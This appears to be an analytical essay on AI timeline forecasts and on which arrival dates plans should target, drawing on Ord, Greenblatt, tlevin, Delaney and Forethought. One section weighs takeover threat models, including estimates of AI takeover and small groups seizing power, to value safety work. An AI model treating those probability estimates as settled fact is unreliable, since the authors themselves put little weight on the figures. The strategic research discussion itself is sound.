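The clearest miss was in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, and the median researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected it in about 2054. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI seems to have solved one in September. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted such a breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

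One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster's early tail was too thin, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. The researchers' median alone proves even less. If their forecasts had been as wide as those of B, the invented forecaster with a 20-year median, they would still have given about a 3% chance to a solution by September 2026. But the result favors, by ten to one, anyone who had given the event a 50% chance over the forecasters who gave it 5%, and it came alongside several other misses in the same direction.

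Those misses weren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so many of his forecasts were too slow at once. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Alexander thinks superforecasters have underestimated AI every year, but some experts he mentions deny there is a problem.

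Other forecasts were too early. For example, progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, though some slippage was to be expected because the scenario was based on the year its authors considered most likely. In the scenario, the leading AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach it until that October.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of the five public predictions it could settle had missed. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, but the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between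 2014 and 2023. The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site collects "the loudest" predictions and uses AI models to check some of its grades, so four out of five is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts fail.

People who announced that something would happen by a given year tended to be too early, while people who gave probabilities tended to assign too little probability to fast progress. Even Lifland and colleagues, who already expected fast progress, called the AI-driven speed-up of November 2026 "very unexpected". This is a reason to suspect that a typical superforecaster's ten percent date for a technical milestone is too late, but the surprises are too few and too closely related to estimate by how much.

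### From benchmarks to arrival

High benchmark scores don't always mean that AI has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. RAND's report cites a study in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options on a popular knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. AI's abilities are also uneven, so a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires.

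Mathematics is better evidence, because nobody could have leaked the answers to open problems. Todd had thought AI might solve hard problems with known answers and still be far from new insights, but the gap was smaller than he expected. However, much of what people do at work is harder to check than a proof. This difference is also why Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, since AI may lack good data for fuzzier tasks.

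Narayanan and Kapoor now focus mostly on what happens after AI gains an ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming "a separate species". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society is transformed. For example, even if AI designs new drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years unless people find ways to speed up testing.

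Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and the results could change their view. They give no arrival dates, but someone who agreed with them could accept an early ten percent date for AI that does well on checkable research tasks and still put transformative AI much later.

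Forecasts of AI's wider effects support part of this view. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo's technical predictions, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then AI agents, mostly held up. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that methods that work for technical trends often fail for political change.

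A ten percent date for TED-AI therefore deserves more trust if it assumes no deliberate slowdown than if it also depends on predicting how governments will respond. The no-slowdown date also deserves more trust than a ten percent date for transformative AI as Ord defines it, because that definition depends on AI's effects on the world.

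## When should plans rest on the median or later dates?

The median or a later date is the right one to plan for when acting too soon does more harm than acting too late. Planning only for the earliest plausible dates can also be a mistake when the best available project takes years to produce results. Such a project would come too late if AI arrived soon, but it may do enough good if AI arrived later to be worth the risk.

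### When acting early does more harm

The newsvendor rule can give late dates as well as early ones. It picks the date by which the chance of arrival reaches E/(E + L), where E is the harm from each year of acting too early and L is the harm from each year of acting too late. Suppose a government expects transformative AI to do the work of doctors and has to decide when to close its medical schools. Patients will go without doctors if it closes them too early, and some students will train for work that no longer exists if it closes them too late. If each year too early does three times as much harm as each year too late, then E is 3 and L is 1, and the schools should close at the 75% date. The 10% date would be far too early, because waiting another year would avoid an average harm of 2.7 and add only 0.1.

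The invented forecasters A and B share a ten percent date of 2029, but they should close the schools at very different times because A's 75% date is in 2035 and B's is around 2081. Someone who gives more than a 25% chance that transformative AI never arrives has no 75% date and should keep the schools open indefinitely. Geoffrey Hinton faced a similar decision in 2016 when he advised that people stop training radiologists. A country that had followed his advice would probably now have too few of them.

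In practice, people often disagree about which mistake is worse. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wants an indefinite pause in frontier AI development as soon as possible. A commenter on Elmore (2025), *Enough about AI timelines*, raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most.

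Elmore replied that trying to time the request was "too galaxy-brained", and that her campaign would gain influence with time and conversation. Another commenter cited research showing that US presidents tend to gain influence when they get laws passed. That research concerns successes, so it is weak evidence about a campaign that asks for a pause and fails. A third argued that governments are very unlikely to agree to a pause without a surge of public concern, which would probably come near the crucial moment anyway. On this view, campaigning now would mostly prepare people for the idea. Shulman and Elmore could disagree about all of this even if they shared a forecast.

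### Projects that take five years

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues for long projects, starting with his own work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time. That leaves an 80% chance that the book will be in time, so it keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected.

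Toby Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. It came out in time, and many people who work on the largest risks tell him it inspired them. Afterward he thought there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

Ord also recommends founding research fields, training students and rising through a large organization. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Examples like this are successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often such projects work.

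If the chance of arrival within five years is 50%, the book keeps only half its expected value. To match a project that does its good immediately, the book would have to do twice as much good when it arrives in time. At Ord's 20% it would need to do 1.25 times as much, and at 80% five times as much.

Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years should stick with it about half the time. In an interview summarized by Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he considers projects with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative, an advantage that would easily make up for losing half their value. Benjamin Todd, replying to Elmore, also put the gain from building skills, organizations or movements at up to about tenfold. A tenfold advantage would justify a project with almost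 a 90% chance of being too late, but neither Ord nor Todd gives measurements to support these multiples.

The 80% figure is also high, because it assumes the book has its whole effect in year five. If the effect instead builds evenly over the following ten years and stops when transformative AI arrives, the book keeps about 58% of its value on a lognormal curve through Ord's 10% and 50% dates. It keeps 69% on B's forecast and 23% on A's, so the book is worth three times as much to B even though both have the same 10% date.

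Elmore sees people make the opposite error. They abandon a project that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for a faster one and end up with something worse. They assume work counts only once it is complete, so they overlook what it would achieve along the way. Some people who ask PauseAI for career advice rule out a PhD for this reason, although Elmore organized students while she was at Harvard.

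### The argument from leverage

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Ord that people should have broad forecasts, but argued that most of them should still work on early arrival. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them matters more. They can also aim their work better, because less will have changed by then. Greenblatt thinks early arrival is riskier and that work usually achieves more where the risk is higher. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, more than work aimed at late arrival would be useful if AI comes early.

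Let p be the probability of early arrival, and let k be how many times more a given amount of work achieves if arrival is early than if it is late. The early cases then contribute p × k to the expected value of the work, and the late cases contribute 1 − p. The early cases contribute more than half when:

k > (1 − p)/p

If p is 10%, k has to be more than 9. If p is 20%, k has to be more than 4, and if p is 50%, more than 1. Ord gives about 20% to arrival in the next five years, while Greenblatt gave 50% to the full automation of AI research in that time, which is a lower threshold. They could therefore agree that work achieves twice as much if arrival is early (k = 2) and still give opposite advice, because the early cases would contribute a third of the value on Ord's probability and two thirds on Greenblatt's.

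Greenblatt's point about transfer lowers the threshold further. Suppose someone must choose between a project aimed at early arrival and one aimed at late arrival, and the late project achieves nothing if AI comes early. Let k now be the good the early project does if AI comes early, divided by the good the late project does if AI comes late. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the required k is 4 if the early project does no good when AI comes late, but only 2 if it still does half as much good as the late project.

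If the early project would do harm in the late case, the required k rises. One reader thought such harm likely because companies such as Anthropic argue that they should be at the frontier since AI may come soon, and then push the frontier forward. Another reader replied that AI companies would push it forward whatever their justification.

Even when the early cases contribute most of the value, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on them. As more people do, each additional person achieves less, and k falls.

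### How much more does early work achieve?

Work to avoid catastrophe has more effect as the risk rises, but only up to a point. A project that improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by a tenth raises the chance of avoiding it by 2.4 percentage points if that chance was 50%, but by less than half a point if it was 5% or 95%. Work that plans for early arrival therefore has the most effect if early arrival would make catastrophe about as likely as not, and much less if it would make catastrophe almost certain.

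In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that which arrival dates to plan for depends on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is overall. Someone who thinks it unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, perhaps around the 20% date, and work on that case. Someone who thinks it very likely should expect humanity to survive mainly if AI comes late, and may do better to prepare for late arrival.

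The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what would happen otherwise. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. Its authors, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, each estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
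|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities, such as the chance that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes control of nearly everything. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a sudden acceleration makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence by then.

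By Taylor's estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and by MacAskill's, 54% more. Working on the 2027 case is better only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in that case than in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now probably could.

Funders probably couldn't spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time, and they can expect to have more money later. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of this funding, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates its resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. For work on making the future better in other ways, such as preventing coups, the authors tentatively favor planning around 2045. Greenblatt has some sympathy with this view but doesn't currently hold it.

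Taylor and MacAskill put little weight on the exact figures, and say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 highest. Their point that k has to include the value of success as well as the chance of achieving it depends less on those figures.

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) uses a worked example to show how much can depend on k. Someone is deciding whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036. With a median arrival date at the end of 2033, skipping the degree gives seven years of work. Taking it gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also worth seven. Using a whole distribution instead of the median makes the degree slightly better.

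tlevin then replaces arrival dates with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, since some of those will come before transformative AI and others after it. Greenblatt put 15% of that importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. The degree gives up the first 15 points and adds 40% to the next 45, a gain of 18, so it wins by 3 points. But if work before 2029 achieves three times as much as work in the following eight years, the 15 points count as 45, and the degree clearly loses.

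The answer changes once that multiplier exceeds 1.2. The figure of three comes from answers to a different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin says it could be totally wrong. Because the choice is so sensitive to leverage, a better forecast of arrival dates wouldn't settle it.

### What can wait?

If AI arrives late, people can do some of the work later. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are "nearsighted" about time. The more distant a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early research may address the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But building a movement or correcting its course might be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits accumulate.

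He therefore recommended more movement building over the next decade, and more specific research in the decades after that. He relied on a poll, apparently Müller and Bostrom's, that had a median date of 2040 (2050 among leading researchers) but a ten percent date of 2022. Someone following his advice strictly would have turned to technical safety research only around 2024. He did allow for some early research, to find out which risks were real and to make the field respectable.

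His distinction is still useful for anyone with a broad forecast. Specific work for early arrival has to happen now, while specific work that matters only if AI arrives in 2040 can mostly wait. But a movement, a research field or an international agreement needs many sequential steps that nobody can rush through at the end. Delaney makes the same exception to the general rule that switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse.

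### Does the AI safety community already favor early dates?

Ord thinks that governments, academics and the wider public do too little to prepare for early arrival. But in his Forethought essay, he warns that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and begun betting on it, though he says it is hard to know what everyone is working on. He was blunter in January 2026, when he suggested a topic in Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), a thread on a forum for effective altruists. He called the community's approach "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". He argued that even if the community's median date is right, it does too little to prepare for the half of cases in which transformative AI comes later.

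Michael Dickens disagreed in a reply to the essay. He thinks the community does too much research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and too little to slow AI down. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely that research is to succeed in time. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) extends the criticism to problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as permanent mass unemployment and the moral status of AI systems. Comparable philosophical questions have seen little progress in 300 years, so he doesn't expect research to solve these problems in ten years. Most research agendas on them assume that research is the way to solve them. He favors a pause, despite doubts that it is achievable.

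One researcher who works on AI and inequality replied that he also wanted a pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, whereas he knew of some ways to reduce inequality.

Ord and Dickens partly measure different things. Ord asks how long projects take to pay off, while Dickens asks whether they would work if AI came soon. A two-year grant to study the moral status of AI looks like a bet on early arrival by Ord's test, but it fails Dickens's test if the question needs decades of work. The community could therefore be neglecting slow projects while funding quick ones that wouldn't help in time. tlevin isn't sure the current balance is far from what the leverage-weighted figures imply. None of them has counted the projects, and Delaney suggests someone should.

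### Which decisions need which dates?

The right part of the distribution depends on the decision:

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| When to have testing and emergency plans ready | The early tail, if being late costs far more than being early |
| When to take a step that does more harm early than late | The median or a later date |
| Whether to start a five-year project | The chance of arrival within five years, and the spread of later dates |
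| Whether to study first or start work now | The whole distribution, weighted by what the work would achieve in each period |
| How to divide a fund between projects | The whole distribution, weighted in the same way |

Elmore argues that a good plan shouldn't need a precise date, and that a project that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. The argument is right for measures that help whenever AI arrives. One commenter pointed out that a country facing 90% unemployment would need the same policies whether it had five years to prepare or seven.

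Other choices do depend on dates, some of them only on the probability that transformative AI will arrive before a particular date. For example, someone deciding whether to specialize in Republican or Democratic politics mostly needs to know how likely the crucial decisions are to come before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Technical researchers need to know how likely transformative AI is to resemble current systems.

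The possibility that transformative AI will arrive late also changes how people should work. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and different companies or countries may lead in AI. Ord concludes that people who take a late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late, and spend less time following AI news.

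In Wiblin's summary, Ord recommends that people specialize in different periods, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one. He also warns against choosing a project just to avoid feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of work obsolete, since a good bet can still lose. Delaney suggests that the community focus on roughly the 30% date, which is about 4.5 years away for A and 9 for B. But Delaney would have staff at AI companies aim much earlier and high-school students aim later, even if they all had the same forecast.
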